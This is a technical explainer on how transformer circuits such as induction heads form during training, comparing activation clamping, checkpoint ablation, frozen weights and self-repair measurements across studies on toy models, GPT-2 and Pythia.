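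Gibson and colleagues mean-ablated one connection between blocks at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the circuit that forms at the drop, the second attention layer gets its information mainly through the first MLP. But a simplified model with no MLPs had the same plateau and sudden drop, so the plateau does not depend on the MLP. A researcher who only ablated the finished model could easily have concluded that the first MLP caused the plateau.

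In the simplified model, two numbers account for most of the change. One, $\delta$, measures how strongly the first attention layer acts as a previous-token head. The other, $\beta$, measures how strongly the second acts as an induction head. Both start at zero, and near the plateau they grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

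Here $N$ is the length of the sequence, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are constants that depend on the chains. For the chains in the experiment, $F_1$ is about 0.08, so with 1,024 states $\delta$ grows by less than 0.00003 per unit of training time. The $N$ in the denominator comes from dilution, as in the biographies. An attention layer that attends equally to every position gives each one a weight of $1/N$, so a single position has little influence on the loss.

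Once $\beta$ and $\delta$ reach about 1, the softmax amplifies further growth and the loss falls steeply. The theory predicts that the time until the drop grows in proportion to $N/\log N$ for a model that predicts only the last state. Doubling $N$ from 512 to 1,024 states would multiply this time by 1.8. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP. They caution that the theory leaves out the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

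This account attributes the long plateau to slow growth and the sudden drop to the softmax, and one explanation could be right without the other. Earlier work cited by Gopalani and colleagues attributes longer plateaus to the softmax. Gopalani and colleagues object that something that shortens a plateau does not necessarily explain why the loss drops suddenly at its end. Results on the sum task support this objection, because the model had a sudden drop without a softmax, while a version with a softmax had a longer plateau.

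### When the MLPs could be the slow part

All these tasks are hard mainly because the model has to find the right tokens. In the sum task, the MLP has to learn the answers for only 256 pairs of numbers, and a network with enough neurons can do that quickly. The finding that attention is slow to learn may therefore be partly due to the tasks researchers chose.

MLPs can have plateaus of their own. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* cites work in statistical physics where a two-layer network without attention learns to imitate another such network by training only its first layer. During the plateau, the neurons in that layer all have similar weights. The loss falls when the weights begin to differ and each neuron learns a separate part of the task.

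A short calculation shows why this takes long and then ends suddenly. Let $u$ be the difference between the weights of two such neurons. If their output weights are equal, exchanging the neurons changes nothing, so the loss cannot depend on the sign of $u$. When $u$ is small and the neurons would do better apart, this gives

$$L \approx L_0 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}u^2, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \lambda u, \qquad u = u_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

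where $L_0$ is the loss on the plateau and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Suppose $u$ starts at 0.01. It takes as long to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1, but the loss depends on $u^2$. Halfway through, the loss has fallen by only about 1% of the total. The formula holds only while $u$ is small, so the end of the drop will look different, but the long flat start does not depend on that.

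The same thing could happen to the MLPs in a transformer, though it evidently didn't delay learning in the matrix task, where randomly initialised MLPs learned without a plateau. A fair test would need a task that puts all the relevant information at one token and requires a difficult function of it, such as whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. If freezing the MLP weights at their final values removed the plateau, and freezing the attention weights at theirs did not, the MLPs would be the slow part.

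In the model trained on biographies, MLPs account for much of the learning after the plateau. Earlier research places the stored facts mainly in these blocks, and Zucchet and colleagues find that the model learns them progressively once attention is in place. This takes a long time, but the loss falls gradually, so a component can account for much of the training time without causing a sudden drop.

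Gibson and colleagues also tested how the speed at which one circuit develops affects whether another forms. With fewer than about 94 different chains in the training data, their model memorises the chains and never forms the induction circuit. With more, the induction circuit usually forms instead. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state, this threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the second MLP the identity of each sequence's chain directly, memorisation became faster and the threshold rose about tenfold.

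For the second result, the experimenters changed the information that the MLP received, which earlier blocks normally have to work out by averaging over the sequence. The large effect suggests that identifying the chain was a major delay in memorisation. The result doesn't show how quickly the MLP could store the chains' probabilities. Testing that would require giving the MLP its final weights at the start.

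### When the circuit forms before the improvement

In grokking, a model fits its training examples early but handles new ones correctly only after much more training. The error on new examples therefore drops suddenly when the training loss is already low. Barez and colleagues summarise evidence from modular addition that a general solution grows gradually during the delay. The model improves suddenly when that solution is complete and training removes the weights that had memorised the examples. On this account, the last step is removing the memorised solution, so no component has to learn its part late.

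In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked at the attention block in such a model, which was trained to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113. Their method searches a block for a set of neurons whose output depends only on a chosen quantity, here $a^2$, and then checks whether that quantity can be read from the output. The accuracy of this check rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The model's accuracy on new examples was still rising slowly at that point. It then climbed quickly and was almost perfect by epoch 17,500. The attention block could therefore compute $a^2$ well before the model gave the right answers.

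Lepori and colleagues got the timing by reading the circuit's output. Their ablation results were much less clear. Removing the circuit for $a^2$ destroyed the model's performance, as expected. But they also searched for a circuit for $b^2$, which the task doesn't require, and removing the neurons they found destroyed performance too. Those neurons did not really compute $b^2$, since their accuracy was 54.9% and guessing would give 50%.

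Lepori and colleagues say that the effect of removing neurons that don't compute the intended quantity is hard to predict. In their later experiments on GPT-2, removing a circuit in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. As a control, they also removed random sets of neurons of the same size, which did not have this effect.

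## What does clamping activations during training show that ablating checkpoints does not?

Clamping activations during training can show whether a component was slow to learn or could only be learned after another one, which ablating it in a checkpoint doesn't show. Researchers set chosen activations to the values a finished circuit would produce, from the first training step onwards, and let gradients train everything else. If a sudden drop in loss then becomes a smooth decline, the drop depended on the model having to learn the clamped part. The main experiments of this kind concern the induction circuit.

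### How induction heads form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens, which these heads help the model continue. They also affect predictions on ordinary text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got better at finishing the name "The Dursleys" once induction heads had formed, because the name occurs several times. But the models got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

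In language models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, which Olsson and colleagues measured as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. This drop was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window and stayed at about 0.4 nats after it. The training loss also showed a visible bump during the window. One-layer models never formed induction heads and had no bump.

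The shared timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, since both might depend on something else, such as the model learning to combine its layers. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the improvement, but there were no such ablations for the largest models.

A second test changed the architecture. In each head $h$, the key at position $j$ became a mixture of that position's key and the previous one:

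$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the model learns $\alpha^h$. A head can now find the token after an earlier "A" without help from a previous-token head. With this change, the improvement appeared even in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. The experiment resembles clamping because it gives the model part of the circuit at the start. But the model still had to learn the mixture, and the finished model had a different architecture from the original.

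### Two smooth parts can make one sudden drop

A model with two weights shows why supplying one part can remove a plateau. Suppose the output is the product $ab$ and the right answer is 1, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(1 - ab)^2$. Gradient descent in small steps changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1 - ab).$$

Each rate contains the other weight as a factor, so both weights learn slowly while both are small. If they start at 0.01, they stay equal, and the product $u = ab$ obeys

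$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1 - u).$$

The ratio $u/(1-u)$ therefore grows as $e^{2t}$ from about 0.0001, so the product $u$ takes about 4.6 time units to reach one half. The loss has fallen by only about 1% at $t = 2$, but $u$ then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between $t = 3.5$ and $t = 5.7$.

If we now clamp $b$ at 1, the other weight follows $da/dt = 1 - a$, which gives $a = 1 - 0.99e^{-t}$. There is no plateau because $a$ grows fastest at the start, and it reaches one half after about 0.68 time units. Starting the weights ten times smaller would add 2.3 time units to the unclamped run but only about 0.01 to the clamped one.

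Singh and colleagues use a version with three vectors. If an asterisk marks the correct values, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j,k} \big(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2.$$

They prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still go down. Moving all three vectors a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the best direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. With two vectors, the decrease would be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much larger when $\varepsilon$ is small, so a third vector makes the plateau harder to leave.

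When three single numbers that each start at 0.01 replace the vectors, their product takes about 99 time units to reach one half. Clamping one number at 1 shortens this to 4.6, and clamping two shortens it to 0.68. Similarly, in the vector simulations, clamping one vector leaves a shorter plateau followed by a drop, and clamping two leaves a smooth exponential curve. This suggests that a researcher could clamp more and more of a circuit in a real transformer until the loss falls smoothly, then conclude that the parts still learning do not slow each other down.

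### Clamping the parts of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues applied this procedure to the image-labelling model described at the start. Each sequence consists of a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then one of the two characters again, which the model has to label. The labels are random in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The task used 50 characters and five labels, and the model had two attention layers with eight heads each.

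On the plateau, the model had narrowed its guess from all five labels to the two in the sequence, which raised accuracy from 20% to 50%. After the loss dropped, accuracy was 99.99%, and the model could also label characters that were not in its training data.

The clamping experiments focus on a single induction head in layer 2, because a model with only that head active in the layer still shows the sudden drop. To give the right label, the circuit has to do three things:

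- *The previous-token step.* A head in layer 1 attends to the previous token and copies it, so that each label's position also holds the character before it.
- *The comparison.* The induction head compares the final character with these copies and attends to the label whose copy matches.
- *Copying.* The induction head turns the label it attends to into a high logit for that label.

The clamps set activations directly. The experimenters supplied the previous-token step and the comparison together by setting the induction head's attention weight on the correct label to 1. They supplied copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels as the logits of those labels.

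Simulating a perfect previous-token head in layer 1 took two passes through the model. The first pass replaced every token except the first and last with its predecessor, so for the sequence A 0 B 1 A, layer 2 received A A 0 B A. This produced the attention patterns that layer 2 would compute with such a head. The second pass used those patterns but took layer 2's values from the original sequence.

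| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One layer 1 head's attention pattern | Everything else | Nearly the same as with nothing clamped |
| The whole previous-token step | Comparison and copying | Drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and comparison | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
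| Previous-token step and copying | Comparison | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token step and comparison | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The "iterations" are probably sequences, which is how the paper's appendix counts training. Each training step used 32 sequences, so 200,000 sequences would be about 6,250 steps.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop comes mainly from the interaction of these three parts. Even with a perfect previous-token step, the model still had a plateau and a drop as long as it had to learn both the comparison and copying. Copying therefore mattered, though earlier work had concentrated on how the head finds the right token and often assumed that copying it was easy.

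The evidence is weaker for the previous-token step than for the other two parts. One clamp isolates copying and another isolates the comparison, but none isolates the previous-token step. The toy model and the other curves suggest that this step would also be learned smoothly on its own, but no clamp tests this directly.

A part can have a smooth learning curve and still be made of smaller parts. Copying a label, for example, involves a product of several matrices, including the head's value and output weights and the final map to logits. In the toy model, such a product causes a long plateau only if its factors start close to zero. The smooth curve therefore shows that the factors of copying didn't slow each other's learning when training began from this model's initial weights.

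### Clamps that make the task easier

Two of the clamps do more than supply a finished part. Normally, layer 1 adds each token and the copy of its predecessor together in the residual stream, and layer 2 has to separate them. The layer 1 clamp presents them in separate passes, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge makes the task a bit easier. They argue that this makes the remaining drop more telling, and they are right about that row of the table. But the extra help may partly explain the shortening from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations.

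The copying clamp gives a logit of minus one billion to every label that is not in the sequence. This limits the model to two possible answers from the start, while the unclamped model has to learn to narrow its answers to those two before it reaches the 50% plateau. The clamp on the induction head's attention does not set the logits or narrow the answers, so its smooth curve is the least confounded result in the table.

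A further experiment varied how good this attention pattern was. The experimenters clamped the head to give, for example, 70% of its attention to the correct label and 30% to the wrong one, and left the other heads in layer 2 active. As the difference between the two weights shrank, the loss still fell exponentially, but more slowly. At equal weights the usual plateau and drop returned, because the clamped head was useless and the model had to learn with the other heads. The effect therefore depends on the information in the attention pattern, since clamping the head to equal weights also disturbed it but did not remove the plateau.

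When the head was clamped to attend only to the *wrong* label, learning was again fast and smooth. The model copied both labels and then subtracted the one the head attended to. A clamp can therefore lead a model to a solution it would not otherwise find, and the learning curve then reflects a different circuit from the one that normally forms.

### What delays the drop when the data get harder

Clamping can also show which part responds to a change in the data. Adding more kinds of character delayed the drop, and so did adding more labels. These delays alone don't show whether both changes make the task harder in the same way.

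With the other parts clamped, adding more kinds of character slowed only the comparison, presumably because the head has to tell more images apart, while adding more labels slowed only copying. When only layer 1 was clamped, the comparison and copying were learned together, and each change delayed learning, which hid the difference between their effects. The result held for most of the five random starting points that Singh and colleagues tried, though in some ordinary runs the model learned 15 labels as fast as 10.

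They suggest that a larger vocabulary might similarly delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Going from 15 labels to tens of thousands of tokens is a large extrapolation, and nobody seems to have tested the idea by clamping activations.

### Why checkpoints give a different picture

The two-weight model shows why ablation cannot find the slow part. Setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero makes the output zero, so the two ablations do the same damage at every checkpoint, even if $a$ reached its final value long before $b$. The damage is tiny early on, when the product is still tiny, and large after the drop, so a plot of it over training would only show the drop again.

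A better measurement on checkpoints is to supply the rest of the circuit. We can take the value of $a$ at each point of the ordinary run, set $b$ to 1, and calculate the loss. This does show which weight is lagging. If $a$ has reached its final value and $b$ has not, setting $b$ to 1 solves the task, while setting $a$ to 1 changes nothing.

But even this measurement rises suddenly for a part that learns smoothly in isolation. In the ordinary run, $a$ is 0.07 at $t = 2$ and reaches one half at about $t = 4.1$. With $b$ clamped at 1 from the start, $a$ is 0.87 at $t = 2$. The checkpoint measurement is accurate, since $a$ does stay small for a long time in the ordinary run and then grow fast. This happens because the gradient of $a$ is multiplied by $b$, but we can't learn this by measuring $a$ alone.

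Singh and colleagues found the same thing in their transformer. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they gave the induction head a perfect attention pattern and measured the loss to see how well the model could copy by then. Copying appeared to emerge suddenly. But when they clamped the same attention pattern throughout training, copying improved smoothly from the start. The checkpoint tests correctly showed that copying developed sooner than the rest of the circuit, but not that copying, unlike the rest, had no interacting parts.

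Researchers call such measurements progress measures. They need only saved checkpoints, which are all that anyone outside the developer can get for many large models. Clamping requires training the model again, and the experimenters estimate that each training step takes about three times as much compute as a measurement because it also computes gradients. However, a clamped model may need far fewer steps, which could make up for this. The extra compute hardly mattered for the small image-labelling model, since a full run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

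### Why frozen weights are a poor substitute

Singh and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which they copied the finished weights of layer 1 into a new model, froze them and trained layer 2. They found that the result depends on the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights. They first trained three models from seeds 5, 6 and 7, and all three learned the task. They then retrained layer 2 from its seed 5 starting weights on top of each model's frozen layer 1. It learned much faster with layer 1 from seed 5 than with the other two.

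All three frozen layers work properly, but they write their results into different directions of the residual stream, and layer 2 has to learn to read from the right ones. In the seed 5 model, layer 1 had trained alongside a layer 2 with these same starting weights, so it had probably learned to write where that layer could already read a little. A layer 1 from another seed lacks this advantage, and two random directions in the 64-dimensional stream typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.12.

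Testing only seed 5 would overestimate how much layer 1 had held back the drop, and testing only seed 6 might underestimate it. Clamping an attention pattern avoids this problem because the pattern specifies which positions to read from, whichever directions the model uses. The same caution applies to the frozen-weight experiments on matrix completion and the sum task. In the sum task, the seed seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because freezing the MLP or the embeddings at weights from the same kind of finished run left the plateau in place. But the size of the speed-up could well vary with the seed.

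The checkpoint that the weights come from matters too. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used a similar attention-only model but kept each character class's label the same throughout training and always included the correct label in the sequence. The model could therefore find the label by matching characters within the sequence, as before, or by remembering the class's label and picking it out from the two in the sequence. It first learned to match and later switched to remembering.

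Next they trained a model on data where only matching works, and it got stuck on a long plateau. When they froze layer 2 and the map to logits at their final values from the earlier run, the new model learned quickly, even though the earlier model was no longer matching by the end of its run. When the earlier model switched strategies, layer 2 hardly changed, while layer 1 stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. Both strategies use the same layer 2, so learning one can help with the other.

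The frozen weights might still have carried traces of the earlier matching phase, so the experimenters ran a stricter test, taking layer 2 from a run on data where only remembering works. The new model learned to match when these weights came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that run, but not when they came from earlier or later. Freezing only the final weights would have suggested that remembering does not help a model learn to match.

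### Heads that a model uses but doesn't need

Clamping can also keep part of a model switched off during training. In the run where the model first matched and then remembered, the previous-token step depended on heads 1, 4 and 7 of layer 1. Ablating these three heads in checkpoints from around when matching worked best reduced matching to chance. Singh and colleagues then retrained the model from the same starting weights with the three heads switched off throughout, and matching still emerged, only slightly later.

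Both results are correct. The trained model relied on those three heads, but it could have learned to match without them, because other heads could take on the role during training. Ablating a component in a checkpoint doesn't let other heads learn to replace it, so it cannot show whether the sudden drop would have happened without that component.

In a further run, the experimenters stopped *every* head in layer 1 from attending to the previous token. This time matching never emerged, but remembering developed on nearly its usual schedule. Remembering therefore did not need matching to develop first, even though matching comes first in ordinary training. Ablating checkpoints from the ordinary run could not have shown this, because in every checkpoint either matching had already emerged or neither strategy had yet formed.

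### Larger models and models with MLPs

The clamped models had two layers and no MLPs. Singh and colleagues also trained two-layer models with MLPs but did not clamp them. With some training data, matching appeared in these models, faded and came back. This made it hard to tell how the models would end up behaving, and the researchers used attention-only models for the main analysis.

An MLP would make the clamps harder to design. In the Markov-chain transformers that Gibson and colleagues studied, the second attention layer got its information mainly through the first MLP. A clamp on the previous-token step would have to include that MLP's output, which, unlike an attention pattern, has no obvious correct value.

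Zucchet and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to a clamping experiment in a larger model with MLPs. They trained an eight-layer model on invented biographies using attention patterns from an already trained model, so they didn't need to know the circuit in advance. But this method supplies all the attention patterns at once, so it can't separate the effect of a previous-token step from that of a comparison step.

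*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* also tests a milder intervention in a model with an MLP trained on the sum task, scaling up the correct attention weights only from step 25, 50 or 75 onwards. The nearly parallel vectors at different output positions immediately became less similar, and the model then solved the task. Starting partway through has the advantage that the rest of the model is in a state produced by ordinary training, whereas a clamp from step 0 trains it under conditions that never normally occur.

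In language models, researchers have mostly suppressed induction heads by changing the loss. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, investigated why a model's predictions become worse at explaining how long people take to read each word, even as the model gets better at predicting text. The decline begins around the time that induction heads and heads that follow grammatical relations form. They first ablated one head at a time in checkpoints of GPT-2-style and Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. If the specialised heads caused the decline, removing them should have improved the fit to reading times more than removing other heads. Some of the correlations were in the expected direction and others in the opposite direction, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

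They then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on the unwanted attention,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} A_{ij},$$

where the sum runs over the pairs of positions that a specialised head would connect. Penalising grammatical attention generally left the finished model's predictions closer to human reading times. Penalising copying gave mixed results. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the heads matter less for what they do in a given checkpoint than for how they change later learning, though they call their evidence somewhat inconclusive, since part of the decline remained.

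Their experiment makes the same comparison between checkpoints and training as the clamping studies, and does so in models with MLPs. But a penalty is less precise than a clamp, because it pushes some attention weights down without fixing them, and its gradients also reach the earlier components that produce those weights. The penalty also required knowing the circuit. In ordinary text, it isn't clear which earlier tokens are similar enough for an induction head to copy from, so for the copying penalty they had to add artificial sequences of repeated random tokens.

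*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses induction in much larger models, with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, by leaving parts of the text out of the loss so that training doesn't reward repetition. Because this changes the training objective without clamping activations, it can show which abilities develop without much copying, but not whether the previous-token step, the comparison or copying delays the drop in loss at that scale. No one appears to have clamped those three parts separately in a language model with MLPs.

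## What happens when components stand in for or depend on one another?

Freezing or removing one component at a time can mislead when components can replace or depend on each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. With two kinds of block, four runs can tell these cases apart.

Suppose a researcher runs an interpolation four times: with nothing frozen, with all attention outputs frozen, with all MLP outputs frozen, and with both frozen. The sharpness is 8 with nothing frozen and 1 with both frozen, where 1 is the value for a straight line. The table gives invented results for the other two runs in three models.

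| What the boundary needs | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MLPs | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Either attention or the MLPs | 7 | 7 | −5 |
| Both attention and the MLPs | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The interaction is

$$S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{attention}} - S_{\text{MLP}} + S_{\text{both}},$$

where each $S$ is the sharpness with the named blocks frozen. It compares how much freezing attention lowers the sharpness when the MLPs can respond with how much it does so when they are frozen. If either kind of block is enough, freezing attention costs 1 while the MLPs respond but 6 once they are frozen, so the interaction is −5. If the boundary needs both, the costs are 7 and 0.

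When either kind of block is enough to produce the sharp transition, each single freeze leaves a sharpness of 7, so neither kind appears to cause it. When both are necessary, each single freeze gives 1, and a researcher who tried only one would conclude that the frozen kind was solely responsible. Even running both single tests leaves some doubt, because two results of 7 could also come from a boundary that LayerNorm makes. In that case, the sharpness might be 6 with both frozen and the interaction 0. Only the run with both frozen can distinguish that case from redundancy.

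The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure sharpness. Slopes multiply from layer to layer. Suppose attention doubles the slope and the MLPs quadruple it, whether or not the other is present. Sharpness is then 8 with both, 4 with only the MLPs, 2 with only attention and 1 with neither. The interaction is 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, even though neither component depends on the other. With the logarithm of sharpness, it is 0. The interactions in the table have the same signs on both scales, but a small positive interaction may not keep its sign.

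### Several heads that can do the same job

The image-labelling model from the clamping experiments has eight heads in its second layer, and all of them act to some extent as induction heads. Accuracy stayed near 98% when Singh and colleagues removed the strongest, Head 3, from the trained model, and it was also about 98% when they kept Head 3 and removed the other seven. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so someone who tested heads only by removing them might have dismissed seven working induction heads.

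Accuracy can hide a head's contribution, partly because it cannot exceed 100%. If several heads each raise the correct label's logit, that logit can still be the highest after one head is removed. The loss is more sensitive, and it fell steadily as the experimenters switched heads on in order of strength, whether or not Head 3 was included. The experimenters therefore describe the heads as additive.

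Singh and colleagues also trained the model from scratch with a single second-layer head. Each head could learn the task alone, but the loss dropped later than with all eight, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to emerge in the full model, but the other heads did not follow the same order in both settings. Head 1 was the second strongest in the full model but the third slowest to learn when trained alone. The researchers wondered whether later heads learn to correct Head 3's mistakes, and found mixed evidence.

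### Heads that act through later blocks

The first layer of the same model affects accuracy almost entirely through the second, which uses the first layer's output both to decide where to attend and to form the values it copies. When Singh and colleagues removed the output of every first-layer head but gave the second layer the attention patterns and values from an ordinary run, accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

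Two kinds of ablation separate these routes. A pattern-preserving ablation removes first-layer heads but keeps the second layer's attention patterns from an ordinary run, so the damage comes through the values. A value-preserving ablation keeps the values and lets the patterns change.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
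| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

Heads 1, 2 and 5 attend to the previous token and matter mainly because they help the second layer find the right label. The other five heads matter mainly because they affect what the second layer copies.

The last row complicates this division. With values preserved, removing the other five heads lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point if heads 1, 2 and 5 are present, but by about 59 points if they are not. The five can therefore partly stand in for the previous-token heads. With patterns preserved, removing heads 1, 2 and 5 barely lowers accuracy if the other five are present, but raises it by about 21 points if they are not. Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads can interfere with the values.

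Freezing the whole first-layer attention block would combine all these effects in one number and wouldn't show where a sudden step arises. The block's output might change smoothly but shift the scores of a later head, whose softmax then switches. In that case, the step would arise in the later head's layer, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the first block.

The same two ablations would work on an activation boundary. At each value of $\alpha$, the researcher would freeze the early block's output but give later heads the attention patterns they had at that $\alpha$ in the unfrozen run. If this restored the boundary, the early block affected it by changing where later heads attend. If preserving their values restored it instead, the block affected it by changing what those heads copy. The boundary might depend on both changes, just as the three parts of the induction circuit need each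 other during training.

### Self-repair

The redundant heads in the image-labelling model are all active in an ordinary run. Self-repair is harder to spot because later components change their outputs only when an earlier one is ablated, during that same forward pass.

According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), McGrath and colleagues (2023) described such compensation between layers in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia 1B on a million tokens of text. They replaced each head's output with its output on other text and compared the fall in the logit with the direct contribution removed. If a head contributes 1.0 directly and the logit falls by only 0.3, other components have made up 0.7. Many heads in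 later layers showed this self-repair, but it was incomplete.

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads called name movers copy that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three. The margin (the correct name's logit minus the other name's) fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

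To check that the backups were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the ordinary run. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing a component in this way prevents it from reacting to an ablation, so it is a useful control in any test where self-repair might hide an effect.

Some self-repair comes from components that normally lower the answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair in this task to two heads that suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress. LayerNorm can also contribute, because it scales up what remains when an ablation reduces the residual stream's norm. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to this rescaling.

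Ahmad and colleagues argue that all self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there before the ablation. They studied models from four families as they judged statements true or false, and varied a key component's activation in steps instead of deleting it. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the normal activation, 0 halfway to its value for the opposite answer, and −1 at that value. They fitted another component's contribution $E$ to the answer with

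$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the component helps the answer more as the key component's signal weakens. A dormant backup that switches on at some threshold would give a flat stretch followed by a rise. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate steps reasonably well.

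That is good evidence for a graded response, but a smooth curve could also fit the intermediate steps. The directions came from a set that Ahmad and colleagues chose for their links to words about truth and falsity, so they are not a sample of everything that might compensate. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. If self-repair generally grows in proportion to the damage, it should blur the result of a freezing test without adding a new step. The response levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, so a more extreme intervention could behave differently.

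### Less repair in larger models

The newest measurements suggest that self-repair weakens with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The fall in the margin, $H$, satisfies

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $R$ is the effect of suppressive heads subtracting less after the removal. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

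When they removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it and ended about 0.05 above its original margin. The 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38. In a second experiment they removed about 0.8 logits and froze the responding heads at their ordinary outputs:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
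|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the protection came from the suppressing heads. These normally reduced its margin by about 25%, compared with about 5% in the largest, so the ablation could release much more suppression. The largest model still had useful backups, since freezing them raised the damage by 0.30, but their effect was spread across more heads. Covering 90% of the helpful head responses took one head in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the largest. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, freezing only the backups increased the drop in margin from 0.48 to 1.32. The larger drop exceeded the removed heads' contribution, which is possible because freezing a head also changes what later components receive.

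A single ablation may therefore hide less of a component's effect in a large model than in GPT-2 small. But this evidence comes from one task with templated sentences, and even the largest of these models is small and old by current standards. OPT, another older model family, showed the same trend.

### Could self-repair explain the boundary result?

In the GPT-2 Large experiment, the boundary remained when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze attention and disappeared when they froze the MLPs. This matches the case in the table where the boundary needs only the MLPs. But the same results could arise if attention and the MLPs normally made the boundary together and the MLPs took over attention's part once it was frozen.

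Replaying recorded outputs would help distinguish these explanations. The researcher would freeze attention as before, but at each $\alpha$ replace every MLP's output with the one recorded at that $\alpha$ in the unfrozen run, so that the MLPs could not adjust to the freezing. If the sharpness were 7 with the MLPs free to respond and 3 with their outputs replayed, the MLPs must have made up for something attention normally wrote. Shinkle and Heimersheim's conclusion that variation in attention is unnecessary would still hold, but the claim that attention normally contributes little would be in doubt.

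### Interactions inside ordinary patching scores

Even a score for one component can contain an interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directions of patching. Each direction gives its own estimate of a component's effect, and the difference between the estimates is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. This is the same kind of interaction that the table defines between attention and the MLPs.

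If $\delta_M$ is how far the component's output moves between the prompts and $\delta_B$ how far the rest of the stream moves, the interaction is

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B.$$

The matrix $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation, so the interaction is zero if that computation is linear. In a grammar task where the two prompts differ by one word, the two estimates gave nearly the same ranking of GPT-2 small's heads, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On one version of the name task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15.

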